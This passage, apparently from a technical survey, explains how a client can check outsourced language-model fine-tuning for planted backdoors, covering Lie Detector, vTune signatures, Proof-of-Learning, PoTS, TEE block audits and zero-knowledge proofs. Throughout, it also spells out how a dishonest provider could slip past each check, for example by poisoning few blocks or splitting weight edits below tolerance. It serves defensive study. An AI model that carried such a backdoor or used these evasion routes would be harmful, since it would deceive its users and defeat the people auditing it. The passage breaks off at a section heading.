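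Suppose each model has only one activation, and three messages give −1, −1 and 2 in the first model and −2, −2 and 4 in the second. In both models, the first two messages give the same activation and the third gives a different one, so CKA is 1 even though the second model's activations are twice as large. If the second model instead gives −1, 2 and −1, the first message's activation matches the third's, and CKA falls to 0.25. CKA compares patterns of similarity between messages rather than individual activations, so the two models can have different architectures.

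In the experiments, a trigger is a patch on an image. The search adjusts two things, a mask m that sets how much of each pixel to replace and a pattern p that supplies the replacement:

x′ = m·p + (1 − m)·x

Here x is the clean image and x′ the altered one. The method searches for a small patch that lowers the CKA between the two models and pushes a model towards the attacker's output. Minimising the combined loss as Wang and colleagues print it, with positive weights, would raise the CKA, so anyone reproducing the method has to reverse the sign of the CKA term.

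### Ruling out false alarms with more training

A patch that makes the models disagree may not be a planted trigger, because a search can also find patterns that exploit natural weaknesses in image classifiers that have no backdoor. Lie Detector therefore trains both models a little more on 10 percent of the clean data, then tests the patch again. If the patch's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the method flags the model as backdoored, on the reasoning that clean training weakens a planted backdoor more than a natural weakness.

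Without this step, the search wrongly flagged 10 to 30 percent of clean models, depending on the architecture. With it, the search flagged none in the same comparison, and the detection rate didn't change. It still gave some false alarms in other tests. A backdoor that survives further training would also pass the 20-point rule, and a provider that knew about the rule could try to build one. Wang and colleagues assume the provider doesn't know how the client will check the models.

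They report average gains over the best earlier methods of 5.4 points for ordinary image classifiers, 1.6 for models that link images with text, and 11.9 for autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, instead gives 4.4, 1.7 and 10.6 points. The 10.6 figure matches their detailed results for LLaVA, one of the autoregressive models, where Lie Detector averaged 91.9 percent and the best earlier method averaged 81.3 percent.

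### From images to text

The two autoregressive models, LLaVA and Mini-GPT4, write text but also accept images, and the triggers in the experiments were patches on those images. Wang and colleagues tested no text-only language model, so we can infer little about the support assistant from their results.

On text, the search would face the same difficulty as other trigger searches, because tokens can't be changed gradually as pixels can. For autoregressive models, the search also uses the attacker's target output, which the firm doesn't know. The firm might find it with BAIT, but only if the backdoor has one fixed output.

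A second provider's model could still replace the base model as the anchor in Haselhorst and colleagues' activation matching, so that ordinary accounting training no longer affects the ranking. This use is untested, but it does not require searching for the trigger.

### What the providers must not share

All three methods make assumptions about the providers that the client can't fully check:

| | RTTD | Verde | Lie Detector |
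|---|---|---|---|
| Honest providers needed | About six, or two of three with repeated jobs | One | One of two |
| If dishonest providers collude | Many errors once they equal or outnumber the honest ones | Still works if one provider is honest | Not tested |
| How similar the jobs must be | Same starting weights, data and settings | Identical in every detail | Same data and task |
| What the client receives | Weights after each sub-run | Final weights, hashes and disputed calculations | Both finished models, with access to activations |

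For RTTD, the absence of collusion means that the malicious providers don't coordinate and don't use the same backdoor or settings. If several return the same backdoored model, their models form a tight group, which RTTD may wrongly identify as the honest group. In Lie Detector, two models with the same backdoor may react to the trigger in the same way, so searching for disagreement may not reveal the backdoor. Wang and colleagues list two backdoored models as a possible outcome but give no separate results for that case.

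Two providers could deliver models with the same backdoor without conspiring. They might rent machines from the same data centre or use the same compromised training software. Hiring providers with different owners and suppliers makes a shared backdoor less likely, but the firm may not be able to identify all the suppliers.

A poisoned base model creates a similar problem even if every provider is honest. When Jia and colleagues gave honest providers a checkpoint that already contained a backdoor, RTTD correctly found that none of them had cheated. The firm would not learn from this result that its model had a backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor, since one in *MetaBackdoor* still worked about 40 percent of the time after such training, with almost no loss of accuracy on the new task.

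The same happens if the contractor has put poisoned examples in the firm's training file. Every honest provider would train the backdoor into its model, and Verde would confirm that the providers had followed the firm's instructions exactly.

To find a backdoor of this kind, the firm has to make the jobs differ in the part it suspects. It could order one model with the contractor's 300 examples and another without them, or start from base models by two developers. The resulting models would then also differ for harmless reasons, so RTTD and Verde would no longer apply. CKA can compare models with different architectures, but Lie Detector would still need a trigger search that works on text.

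## Re-checking the work: planted examples and repeated training steps

A firm with only one provider has no second model to compare, but it can still check parts of the provider's work. It can plant a few recognisable examples in its file to find out whether the provider trained on the file. It can also have an auditor repeat some of the training steps and check whether they produce the weights the provider reported.

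### A backdoor the client plants itself

Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *vTune*, use a backdoor for the client's own benefit. The client adds examples that teach the model a harmless secret reaction. If the returned model shows the reaction, the provider must have trained on at least some of those examples. The method has four steps:

1. The client gives a language model a few rows of its data, and the model writes a prompt asking for unusual text on a similar subject.
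2. Another language model follows that prompt and writes two odd phrases. One is the trigger and the other is the target output, which Zhang and colleagues call the signature.
3. The client takes some ordinary examples, usually 0.5 percent of the file, and adds the trigger to the end of each question and the signature to the start of each answer.
4. When the model comes back, the client sends it about ten of these questions and counts the answers that begin with the signature.

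The accounting firm could plant 50 such examples among its 10,000 conversations. In one example, the user might ask how to correct a paid invoice and end with "quiet ledgers drift past the orchard". The answer would open with "copper lanterns audit the tide" and then explain how to correct the invoice. The test needs only text, so it works through an API.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on seven datasets. On five of them, Llama-2-7B gave the signature for at least 98 percent of the planted questions. The rate was 60 percent on a coding dataset and 36 percent on Japanese news summaries. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. On a recipe dataset, five planted examples were enough whether the file had 1,000 or 100,000 examples, while one or two had no effect. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data.

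### The chance of passing by luck

Suppose the provider skipped the training and tries to guess the signature. Let p be the probability of the likeliest phrase that the generating model could have written, which is the provider's best guess. If the client sends N questions, requires a share r of the answers to match, and treats each answer as a separate guess, the chance of passing is

P = Σ C(N, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)^(N − j), summed over j from rN to N

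The planted examples all have the same signature, so a provider that guesses it once gets all ten questions right. If p is one in a million, the chance of passing is therefore also one in a million. The formula for P gives a much smaller chance, about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁸ with a pass mark of five, because it treats the ten guesses as independent.

The p-values that Zhang and colleagues report appear to be estimates of p itself. They range from about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ to 10⁻³³, with a value of 1.85 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for the recipe dataset. They are probably much too small, because the researchers used the probability of the most likely phrase in a sample of 1,600, and a phrase outside the sample could be more likely. For comparison, the probability of guessing ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 is about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The phrases in the paper, such as "Intricate flavorfulness and nice textures are concerted",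 are odd but more predictable than random tokens. The error has little practical importance, because even a probability of one in a billion would rule out luck.

An honest provider can fail the test. After three epochs on the Japanese summaries, the small Gemma model produced the signature for only 19 percent of the planted questions. At that rate, a test of ten questions would produce no signatures about 12 percent of the time. A client whose model fails should send the rest of the planted questions before complaining to the provider.

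### How a provider could cheat the test

The p-value applies to a provider that has to guess the signature, but a real provider has the training file that contains it. The provider could look for the planted examples and train only on those.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the planted examples in 11 files. It succeeded only once, in a file of 100 examples with ten planted. They also searched for repeated phrases, starting with the most frequent. With three-word phrases, the search covered nearly the whole file before it reached part of the signature. With ten-word phrases, it covered only 0.5 percent of the recipe file, about the share that was planted. The researchers consider this attack unreliable because the provider doesn't know how long the phrases are. But a provider could try several lengths, and the same ten odd words at the end of 50 unrelated questions would be easy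 to recognise.

A provider could also save money by training on a random part of the file. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 50 planted examples among 10,000 and a pass mark of half, the provider would need to train on about half the data for an even chance of passing. This assumes that the model reacts only to the planted questions it was trained on. But backdoors usually work on new prompts too, and the recipe experiments needed only five planted examples. A random 1,500 of the 10,000 examples would include at least five of the 50 about 89 percent of the time, so the provider could probably skip 85 percent of the data and still pass.

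The firm might do better with ten pairs of trigger and signature, each in five examples. A provider that used only 1,500 examples would include all five for a particular pair less than once in 10,000 attempts. Each phrase would also be harder to find by searching for repetition. This variant is untested, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether three or four examples are enough.

A provider that also hosts the model could pass the test without training at all. It could store the firm's file and return the stored answer whenever a question matches one in the file. This would work because the test as described reuses the planted questions exactly. Adding the trigger to new questions would defeat a simple look-up.

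### What a pass leaves open

Zhang and colleagues ran their vTune test on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Both models reacted to every planted question, and the researchers conclude that OpenAI performs the service "as stated". Their evidence supports only the claim that OpenAI trained the models on at least part of the data. They acknowledge that the test can't confirm the number of training iterations or distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA. Jin and colleagues write that vTune catches only a provider that skips fine-tuning completely.

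Passing the planted-example test is no evidence against a malicious backdoor. A provider that trains on the firm's whole file and adds 200 poisoned examples of its own will still pass, because the test only measures whether the provider trained on the firm's file.

The planted backdoor could interfere with a later scan. BAIT reports the most predictable sequence it finds, which might be the firm's signature instead of the attacker's bank details. The firm would have to exclude its signature and look at the next candidate.

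### Proof-of-Learning and its weak points

To find out whether the provider added anything, someone has to repeat the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to do this from a log. The trainer saves the weights every k updates, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch, and hashes that fix the contents of those examples. An auditor loads the saved weights Wₜ, repeats the next k updates, and compares the result W′ₜ₊ₖ with the trainer's Wₜ₊ₖ. The auditor accepts that part of the log if

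d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance between sets of weights. The tolerance δ has to be larger than the differences that hardware causes in honest training, but well below the distance between two models trained separately. On an image classifier, repeating one update at a time produced an error of about 0.1 percent of the distance between separately trained models, while repeating the whole run from the start produced an error of about 95 percent of that distance. The auditor can therefore check only short stretches of training.

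Repeating the training in short stretches requires many saved copies of the model. If the firm ordered full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, each copy would take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving one every 100 updates in a job of 1,500 would take 210 gigabytes, and saving one after every update would take 21 terabytes.

To reduce the auditor's work, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues suggest repeating only the largest updates in each epoch, because forged logs tend to contain sudden jumps. This suits the dispute they mainly had in mind, in which a thief claims to have trained a stolen model and wants to forge a log for less than the cost of training it. A provider planting a backdoor does train the model, and may pay extra to hide what it did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) treats this as a separate and apparently harder problem, in which the cheater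 might spend twice the cost of the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) also sets a stricter standard, aiming to stop every computationally feasible attack.

Poisoned examples don't have to cause large updates. Seddik and colleagues argue that Proof-of-Learning misses backdoors for this reason, and that the method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* also fails to detect them.

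The protocol is also vulnerable to the forgers it was designed to stop. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, show that a forger can hide false updates within the tolerance and influence which updates the auditor checks. They conclude that nobody can prove such a protocol secure without a better theory of how training behaves. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists an attack-resistant version as a task for future research.

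### Repeating one step for the last layers

Seddik and colleagues designed Proof-of-Training-Steps, or PoTS, to catch backdoors while training is still under way. The auditor checks single updates and recalculates only the last layers of the model:

1. The trainer and the auditor start with the same weights.
2. The trainer performs one update and reports the new weights, the batch of examples and the settings.
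3. The auditor runs the same batch through the model, but updates only the last layers.
4. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers.

The auditor accepts the step if

‖W(auditor) − W(trainer)‖₂ < ε

The left side is the straight-line distance over the checked layers only. If the auditor gets (0.500, 0.200) for two weights and the trainer reports (0.503, 0.196), the distance is √(0.003² + 0.004²) = 0.005. If ε is 0.002, the auditor rejects the step because the distance exceeds it.

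When re-checking a single training step, the auditor can update only the last layers, because each layer's update is computed from the weights at the start of the step. Over several steps, the auditor's last layers should differ from the trainer's, because the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's haven't. When Seddik and colleagues checked two to four steps together on a Llama model, detection got worse.

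The auditor sets ε by repeating honest training several times with its normal randomness, measuring the distances between the results, and taking a high quantile of those distances. If ε is the 99th percentile, an honest step fails 1 percent of the time. Checking all 1,500 steps of the firm's job would produce about 15 false alarms, so the auditor would need a higher threshold or a rule that requires several failures.

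### What PoTS detected

Seddik and colleagues used the same four small models and poisoned batches as in the experiments where backdoors affected ordinary answers. They measured how far the attacker's weights and an honest trainer's weights each were from the auditor's, then divided the attacker's distance by the honest trainer's. A ratio near 1 means that the attacker looks honest.

When the auditor checked only the output layer, which turns the model's activations into a score for every possible next token, the ratio rose clearly at a 10 percent poisoned share in Falcon and both Qwen models, but only at 50 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. This gap is serious because one update with 10 percent poisoning had already made Llama's backdoor work on more than half of the triggered instructions. The researchers then added one, three or five of the preceding layers to the check, and even a few extra layers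 made the attacks easier to detect, including the lightly poisoned ones in Llama.

A higher ratio is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of attacks the rule would catch at a fixed false positive rate. Even the lowest poisoned share tested was higher than a careful provider would need. If a provider put each of 200 poisoned examples in a different one of the firm's batches of 20, no more than 5 percent of any batch would be poisoned.

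Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it. The method can't get much faster, because the auditor still has to run the batch through the whole model, which takes roughly a third of the work in a normal update.

Seddik and colleagues also tested a trainer that reported one update but secretly performed one to three more on poisoned batches between checks. The auditor detected this every time on the smallest Qwen model. With three hidden steps, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned step. The share of poisoned data made little difference, so the check was probably reacting mostly to the extra training.

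A provider that knows which layers the auditor checks could do better by calculating an honest update for those layers and a poisoned one for all the others. The auditor would then find nothing wrong in the comparison and would start the next check from the tampered weights. Seddik and colleagues' attackers poisoned the update to the whole model, so their results don't cover this case. To close the gap, the auditor would have to repeat some steps for every layer, which takes as much computation as the original training did for those steps.

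### Getting the same result on different hardware

PoTS assumes that the trainer and the auditor have identical hardware, and Seddik and colleagues ran all their experiments on one type of graphics processor. If the two used different processors, the rounding differences that Verde has to eliminate would make their results differ even if the trainer was honest.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for an auditor to repeat training exactly on a different type of processor. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final weights need and rounds the results regularly. When a result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it went, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method reproduced training exactly across three types of processor, though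 the largest language model tested, GPT-2, had only 117 million parameters.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) did the same for the complete training of a larger model by fixing the order of every calculation, as Verde does. Anyone can repeat any training step bit for bit on a consumer graphics card or an Apple computer, but the main matrix calculations ran several times slower than with standard software. If fine-tuning were equally reproducible, the auditor could set ε to zero, and a single poisoned example in a batch would almost certainly show up in the layers the auditor checks.

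### Which clients could use it

A client needs an auditor with suitable hardware, and the auditor needs the full weights before and after each step it checks. A client with only API access can't arrange this unless the provider lets the checks run inside secure hardware, as Jin and colleagues propose. PoTS is a poor fit for most LoRA jobs because LoRA usually doesn't train the output layer. An auditor could instead repeat whole LoRA updates and compare the adapters. Saving a 200-megabyte adapter after each of the 1,500 updates would take 300 gigabytes, but repeating whole updates would lose most of the time saved by checking only the last layers.

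The protocol fits best inside a large organisation. Seddik and colleagues give the example of a team supervisor auditing a developer, and the two would probably share machines. The accounting firm would have to hire an auditor, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest a non-profit organisation or a rival provider. Having the auditor check every step would raise the bill by at least a third. A client with enough computing power to check every step itself would have almost enough to do the training.

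Random checks take much less compute. Suppose training takes 1,500 updates over three epochs, and the provider puts one poisoned example in each of 600 batches. Ten random checks would take less compute than ten updates and would include at least one of those batches 99.4 percent of the time, although the check would still have to detect one poisoned example among 20. If the provider tampered with only one update, ten checks would include it 0.7 percent of the time.

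The auditor could also concentrate on steps that look suspicious. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for outsourced fine-tuning, the provider's record includes the loss and the size of each update, sealed so the provider can't change them later. The auditor repeats more of the training where these figures look unusual. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 percent in tests where the provider had used the wrong learning rate. When the provider skipped updates without making the figures look unusual, the audit took 38 percent longer.

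## Committing to the whole run: secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor who repeats training steps has to see the weights, which the provider of a proprietary model won't allow. One way around this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and can attest to what code it ran. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else. With either method, the provider first commits to the run's intermediate results, which means it can't change them later.

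### How AFTUNE divides a run into blocks

Running the whole job inside a TEE is rarely practical. The TEE that Jin and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take 28 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even an image model small enough to fit took 211 seconds inside the TEE and 7 seconds outside. Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains the model on ordinary hardware and uses the TEE only to check parts of the training afterwards.

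The pieces come from a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. A block might cover four neighbouring layers over eight consecutive steps. Everything that happens inside a block follows from the numbers that enter at its edges, so the provider only has to record the edges. The audit works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before it signs any contract, and the client hashes its own training data.
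2. During training, the provider saves the activations and gradients that pass between neighbouring groups of layers at every step. At the start and end of each group of steps, it also saves the weights and the optimiser's state (running figures that some training methods keep for each weight).
3. The provider sends the client a hash of everything it saves.
4. Once the client has all the hashes, it picks some blocks at random.
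5. For each of these blocks, the TEE loads the saved numbers, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculations. The block passes if ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ stays below a small tolerance, where y is the provider's recorded result and ŷ is the TEE's. The client learns only whether the block passed.

The check can rely on hashes that the provider calculated because neighbouring blocks share an edge, and each edge has only one hash. If the provider records 2.5 as the output of a block that really produces 2.0, that block fails. If it records 2.0 but continues with 2.5, the next block fails. The chain starts from the published base model and the client's own data, so a provider that departs from the agreed training must leave at least one block whose recorded output doesn't follow from its recorded input.

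### What the recording and the audit cost

Jin and colleagues tested two language models and two image models. Smaller blocks take less time to check but require more hashing and storage, so most of the figures are ranges. The storage figures are for 2,048 training examples.

| Model and training | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 s |
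| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 13–14% | 151–152 GB | 41 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 16–17% | 115–118 GB | 34 s |
| DINOv2-Giant (images), all weights | 25–83% | 10–35 GB | 9–74 s |
| ViT-Large (images), all weights | 26–71% | 2–7 GB | 9–22 s |

The full fine-tuning runs used a simple optimiser that stores no extra values. With AdamW, a common optimiser that stores two extra values per weight, the overhead for Llama rose from 21 to 33 percent and the time to check a block rose from 48 to 83 seconds.

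LoRA saves less storage than one might expect, because the activations and gradients take up as much space as they do without it. The accounting firm's job passes 30,000 examples through the model. If its conversations were about as long as those in the experiments, the provider would have to store about 1.7 terabytes until the audit for a LoRA run on Llama.

Suppose the firm instead orders full fine-tuning of a model with 32 layers. If each block covers four layers and eight steps, the 1,500 updates make 8 × 188 = 1,504 blocks. At 48 seconds per block, checking all of them would take about 20 hours in one TEE, or two hours in ten TEEs in parallel. Checking 300 blocks would take four hours in one TEE.

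### The odds of checking the right block

In a larger run with 10,000 blocks, suppose the provider tampers with 1 percent of them and the client checks 300 at random. Each check misses the tampering with probability 0.99, so all 300 miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The client therefore has about a 95 percent chance of catching the provider. If the provider tampers with only one block, the chance is 300 in 10,000, or 3 percent.

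| Tampered blocks among 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Random checks are good at catching a provider that skips work to save money. According to Jin and colleagues, a client that checks 5 percent of the blocks has a 99.3 percent chance of noticing that the provider skipped half the steps, because half the blocks are then false.

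A backdoor may require tampering with far fewer blocks. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's best strategy against random checks is to tamper with as few blocks as possible. In the firm's job, a provider could put 200 poisoned examples into ten consecutive batches, falsifying the input to as few as two blocks. In that case, 300 random checks would find at least one of the two 36 percent of the time. An even narrower attack is plausible, since Seddik and colleagues planted working backdoors in small models with a single update.

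Poisoned examples enter the model at its first layers, so Jin and colleagues recommend concentrating checks on the input blocks there instead of choosing blocks at random. In their calculation for Llama-3.1-8B with 10 percent of the data poisoned, checking 20 percent of all blocks at random gives a 35.9 percent chance of detection, while checking input blocks gives 97.8 percent with half the computation. The second figure seems to assume that the client uses all its checks on input blocks, which would cover about 85 percent of them. The firm could check all 188 of its input blocks in two and a half hours, less time than the 300 random checks would take, and would be certain to find the poisoned batches.

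Checking only the input blocks would miss some kinds of poisoning, however. The desired responses also enter at the other end of the model, where the training procedure calculates the loss. If a provider changed the responses only there, the input blocks would still be correct. The firm should therefore check the blocks containing the last layers too, which would double the checking time to five hours.

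### Edits to the weights

A provider can also change the weights directly without altering the data. Jin and colleagues tested two such attacks, BadEdit and Concept-ROT, by editing four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The edits fell within two blocks, and recomputing those blocks gave results far from the provider's. Detection depends on whether the client chooses to recompute either block.

An attacker who knows the grid could confine the edit to one block, and the firm's 300 random checks would include that block only 20 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues calculate a 50 percent detection rate for one such case, even when the client checks half the blocks. If the client misses the false block, every later block will pass, because the provider has continued honestly from the altered weights.

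The firm could always check every block in the last 100 or so updates, which would take about an hour and a half. The attacker would then have to make the edit earlier, and the clean training that follows might weaken the backdoor. The client should also wait until training ends before auditing, because otherwise the provider can watch when the TEE is running and learn something about which blocks the client prefers. The client can rule out even a single false block only by checking every block in the run, which Jin and colleagues suggest for very cautious clients.

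Even a complete check has to allow for rounding differences between the TEE's processor and the provider's graphics cards. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to the weights that would plant a backdoor or alter a chosen answer. The smallest they found were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors.

That comparison is reassuring about one large change but not about many small ones. If a backdoor needs a change 100 times as large as the tolerance, the provider could in principle add a hundredth of it in each of 100 groups of steps, and every block would pass. Nobody has tested this on AFTUNE, but it resembles the weakness that Fang and colleagues found in Proof-of-Learning.

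The audit also relies entirely on the TEE. Jin and colleagues do not analyze attacks on the TEE itself, although the suspected provider may well control the building where the machine is kept.

### Proving a LoRA update in zero knowledge

Zero-knowledge proofs need neither sampling nor secure hardware, but they require much more computation. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, also known as VeriLoRA, that proves that every calculation in a LoRA update was done correctly. The proof covers the model's output, the gradients and the change to the adapter, without revealing the weights or the training data to the client.

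The method relies on the fact that a verifier can test whether two polynomials are equal by comparing them at one random point. Suppose the provider claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 4x + 2. The two sides are equal only at x = 0, so a random value of x will almost certainly expose the error. At x = 5, for example, the left side is 42 and the right side is 47.

A language model's computation is mostly matrix multiplication, and zkLoRA represents each matrix as a polynomial. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. The proof reduces the check to 36 short rounds, each with a fresh random number, and then evaluates each matrix's polynomial at one random point. The random numbers come from a set of about 2²⁵⁴, so a false result has a negligible chance of passing. The provider commits to the matrices beforehand, so it can't adjust them after learning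 the random numbers.

Some functions in the model don't have a convenient polynomial form. For these, Liao and colleagues use public tables that list the correct output for each input, and the provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table. Each table has 65,536 entries, so the proof splits larger inputs into several digits and looks up each one.

The experiments used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and ran on one high-end graphics processor. For an update on a single training example, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and committing to the intermediate results took another 156 to 554 seconds. The client could then verify the proof in less than four seconds.

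The firm's job processes 30,000 examples. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, proving the job would take 42 days for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the commitments would take another 54 days. Larger batches might allow examples to share some of the work, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Tying the proof to the client's data

Correct arithmetic is little help if the provider trains on the wrong examples. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) ties the training to a declared dataset and a written policy.

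The scheme hashes each example, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the provider show that an example belongs to the dataset by supplying one hash per level, which would be 14 hashes for the firm's 10,000 conversations. The scheme also fixes the base model, learning-rate schedule, adapter size and other settings, so the provider can't change any of them without invalidating the proof.

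In the scheme's public mode, a shared random seed determines which examples go into each batch. This prevents the provider from planting a backdoor by choosing the order of the examples, a risk that Jia and colleagues raised. In private mode, the provider hides which examples it used but proves that they came from the dataset. The policy can also limit the number of examples of a certain type, such as medical examples, in each epoch.

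The provider proves each update separately, and the scheme combines these proofs into one for the whole run. Akgül and colleagues report that proving an update on texts of 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds for adapters with r = 8 and 31.2 seconds for r = 16. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than 200 milliseconds to check. When they altered the learning rate or another optimiser setting, the proof failed at once. The approximations that make the proof possible raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent.

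At 16.8 seconds per update, the firm's 1,500 updates would take seven hours to prove, which is feasible. But the figure needs independent confirmation. At the standard setting of 64 examples per update, each example would take about a quarter of a second, more than 400 times faster than the quickest result in zkLoRA. Akgül and colleagues used up to four graphics processors, which explains only a small part of the gap. The rest is hard to explain because their description of the experiments doesn't give the base model's name or size.

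Both systems train only adapters because the provider has to prove how every trained weight changed, and an adapter has far fewer weights than the full model. The original weights stay the same, so the provider can commit to them once. It still has to prove each pass through the full model, so even a tiny adapter requires a lot of computation. Doubling the text length to 4,096 tokens raised the proving time from 16.8 to 40 seconds. Akgül and colleagues say that proving full fine-tuning remains computationally demanding, and they don't claim their scheme is ready for it.

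### Certificates that limit the size of an update

It is much cheaper to prove something about the finished update than about the training that produced it. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, describe zero-knowledge proofs that the difference between two models, Δ, stays within an agreed limit. They cover three kinds of limit:

- Norm. The overall size of the change, √(Σ Δᵢ²), is at most ε.
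- Rank. Each weight matrix changes by a matrix of rank r or less, as it does when the provider trains a LoRA adapter with that r.
- Sparsity. At most k weights change.

The rank proof uses the same idea as zkLoRA. A matrix has rank 8 or less if it is the sum of eight matrices, each made by multiplying one column by one row. The provider commits to the eight column-row pairs, and the verifier tests at a random point whether their products add up to the claimed change. The test rejected every update in 500 trials where the real rank was 16.

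To check the norm of Δ, the proof multiplies each entry by a random +1 or −1 and adds the results. If Δ has the two entries 0.3 and 0.4, the total is equally likely to have size 0.7 or 0.1. The average squared total is 0.25, which is the square of the norm (0.5). A large update thus tends to produce large totals, and the test rejects it if any total exceeds a cut-off.

Shang and colleagues report that this test, with 40 totals, rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the allowed size. That result doesn't fit their formula for the cut-off, which gives ε√(2 ln(80/0.005)), or 4.4ε. A single total for an update of size 1.5ε would exceed that cut-off only about 0.3 percent of the time, so 40 totals would catch about 13 percent of such updates. The norm test needs checking before anyone relies on it.

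They also certified a LoRA fine-tune of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Generating the proofs took 6.2 minutes and checking them took about 10 milliseconds, although the prototype simulated some of the cryptography. The proofs are for clients who can't see the weights. An accounting firm that holds the weights and has an open base model doesn't need them, because it can measure the difference between the two models itself.

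### Whether a limit can exclude a backdoor

A certificate of this kind can expose a provider that changed more than the contract allowed, but a backdoor can stay within the limit. Some backdoored adapters in the PEFTGuard collection had a rank as low as 8. A certificate for rank 8 would accept those adapters along with clean ones, because the backdoor and the task share the same low-rank matrices.

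A limit on the update's norm is no better if it leaves room for useful training. Shang and colleagues point out that, under certain assumptions, an update of size ε can change the model's output by at most Lε, where L measures the model's sensitivity to its weights. This bound applies to ordinary prompts as well as triggered ones. An ε small enough to stop the assistant from switching to an attacker's bank details would probably also stop it from learning the firm's own answers, which may differ just as much from the base model's.

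A sparsity limit comes closest to excluding a known attack. The Lazarus technique changes fewer than ten neurons, or up to about 37,000 weights if each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, so a limit of 200 changed weights would rule it out. That limit would also rule out an ordinary LoRA job, which changes nearly every entry in each matrix it adapts. A sparsity limit is therefore useful mainly for parts of the model that the training should not change, where the firm can demand no change at all.

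Shang and colleagues accept that their method limits how the weights change, "not how the model behaves", and recommend testing behaviour as well.

### What a fully verified run leaves open

If the provider proves every step of the firm's job, the proof rules out the 200 extra examples and any direct edits to the weights. Like Verde, it doesn't protect the firm from its contractor, whose poisoned examples are in the dataset the firm hashed. A provider that left them out would fail verification. Limiting the number of examples from each source wouldn't help much either, because a backdoor needs so few.

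The base model may also contain a backdoor before fine-tuning starts. AFTUNE requires the provider to publish the base model's hash before agreeing to any job, so the provider can't prepare a special model for one client or switch to a different one later. If the model is open, the firm can also compare the hash with the developer's release. But the hash only identifies the model, so every later check would still pass if the developer had planted a backdoor against all its clients before publishing the hash, or had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text.

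Finally, the provider can train the right model and serve another. To catch this, AFTUNE records each answer much as it records a training step. The client chooses an answer, and the TEE checks that the weights match the verified model and recalculates some of the layers. For the two language models, recording made each request 4 to 15 percent slower and stored about 1 to 4 megabytes, and a check took 6 to 27 seconds. These figures seem to be for a single pass through the model. A chatbot makes one pass for every token it writes, so long answers would take more time and storage.

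Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for this. Jin and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes to prove one token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer would take about a day.

Checks on answers also need more numerical precision than checks on training. Jin and colleagues found that when a model runs in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a provider could change its answer by altering its activations by no more than the normal rounding error. They doubt that a provider could calculate such a change quickly enough to answer a live request, but they still recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory.

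If the provider altered only one answer in 10,000, random checks would probably miss it. But the firm can also check answers that people complain about. Suppose a customer reports that the assistant gave out an unknown bank account. If the provider still has the records, the firm can have that answer recalculated in the TEE. If the result doesn't match, the provider altered the answer or used another model. If it matches, the verified model produced the bank details, and the firm should look for a backdoor in its training file or the base model.

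## Cleaning or monitoring a model that may be backdoored

A client can finish all its checks and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. Suppose the accounting firm has the weights of its support assistant. The scanners found nothing, but payroll questions ranked oddly high in the comparison with the base model. The firm has no proof that the provider tampered with the model, and it needs an assistant. It can try to remove any backdoor by changing the model, or use the model as it is and monitor its answers.

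### More training may leave the backdoor in place

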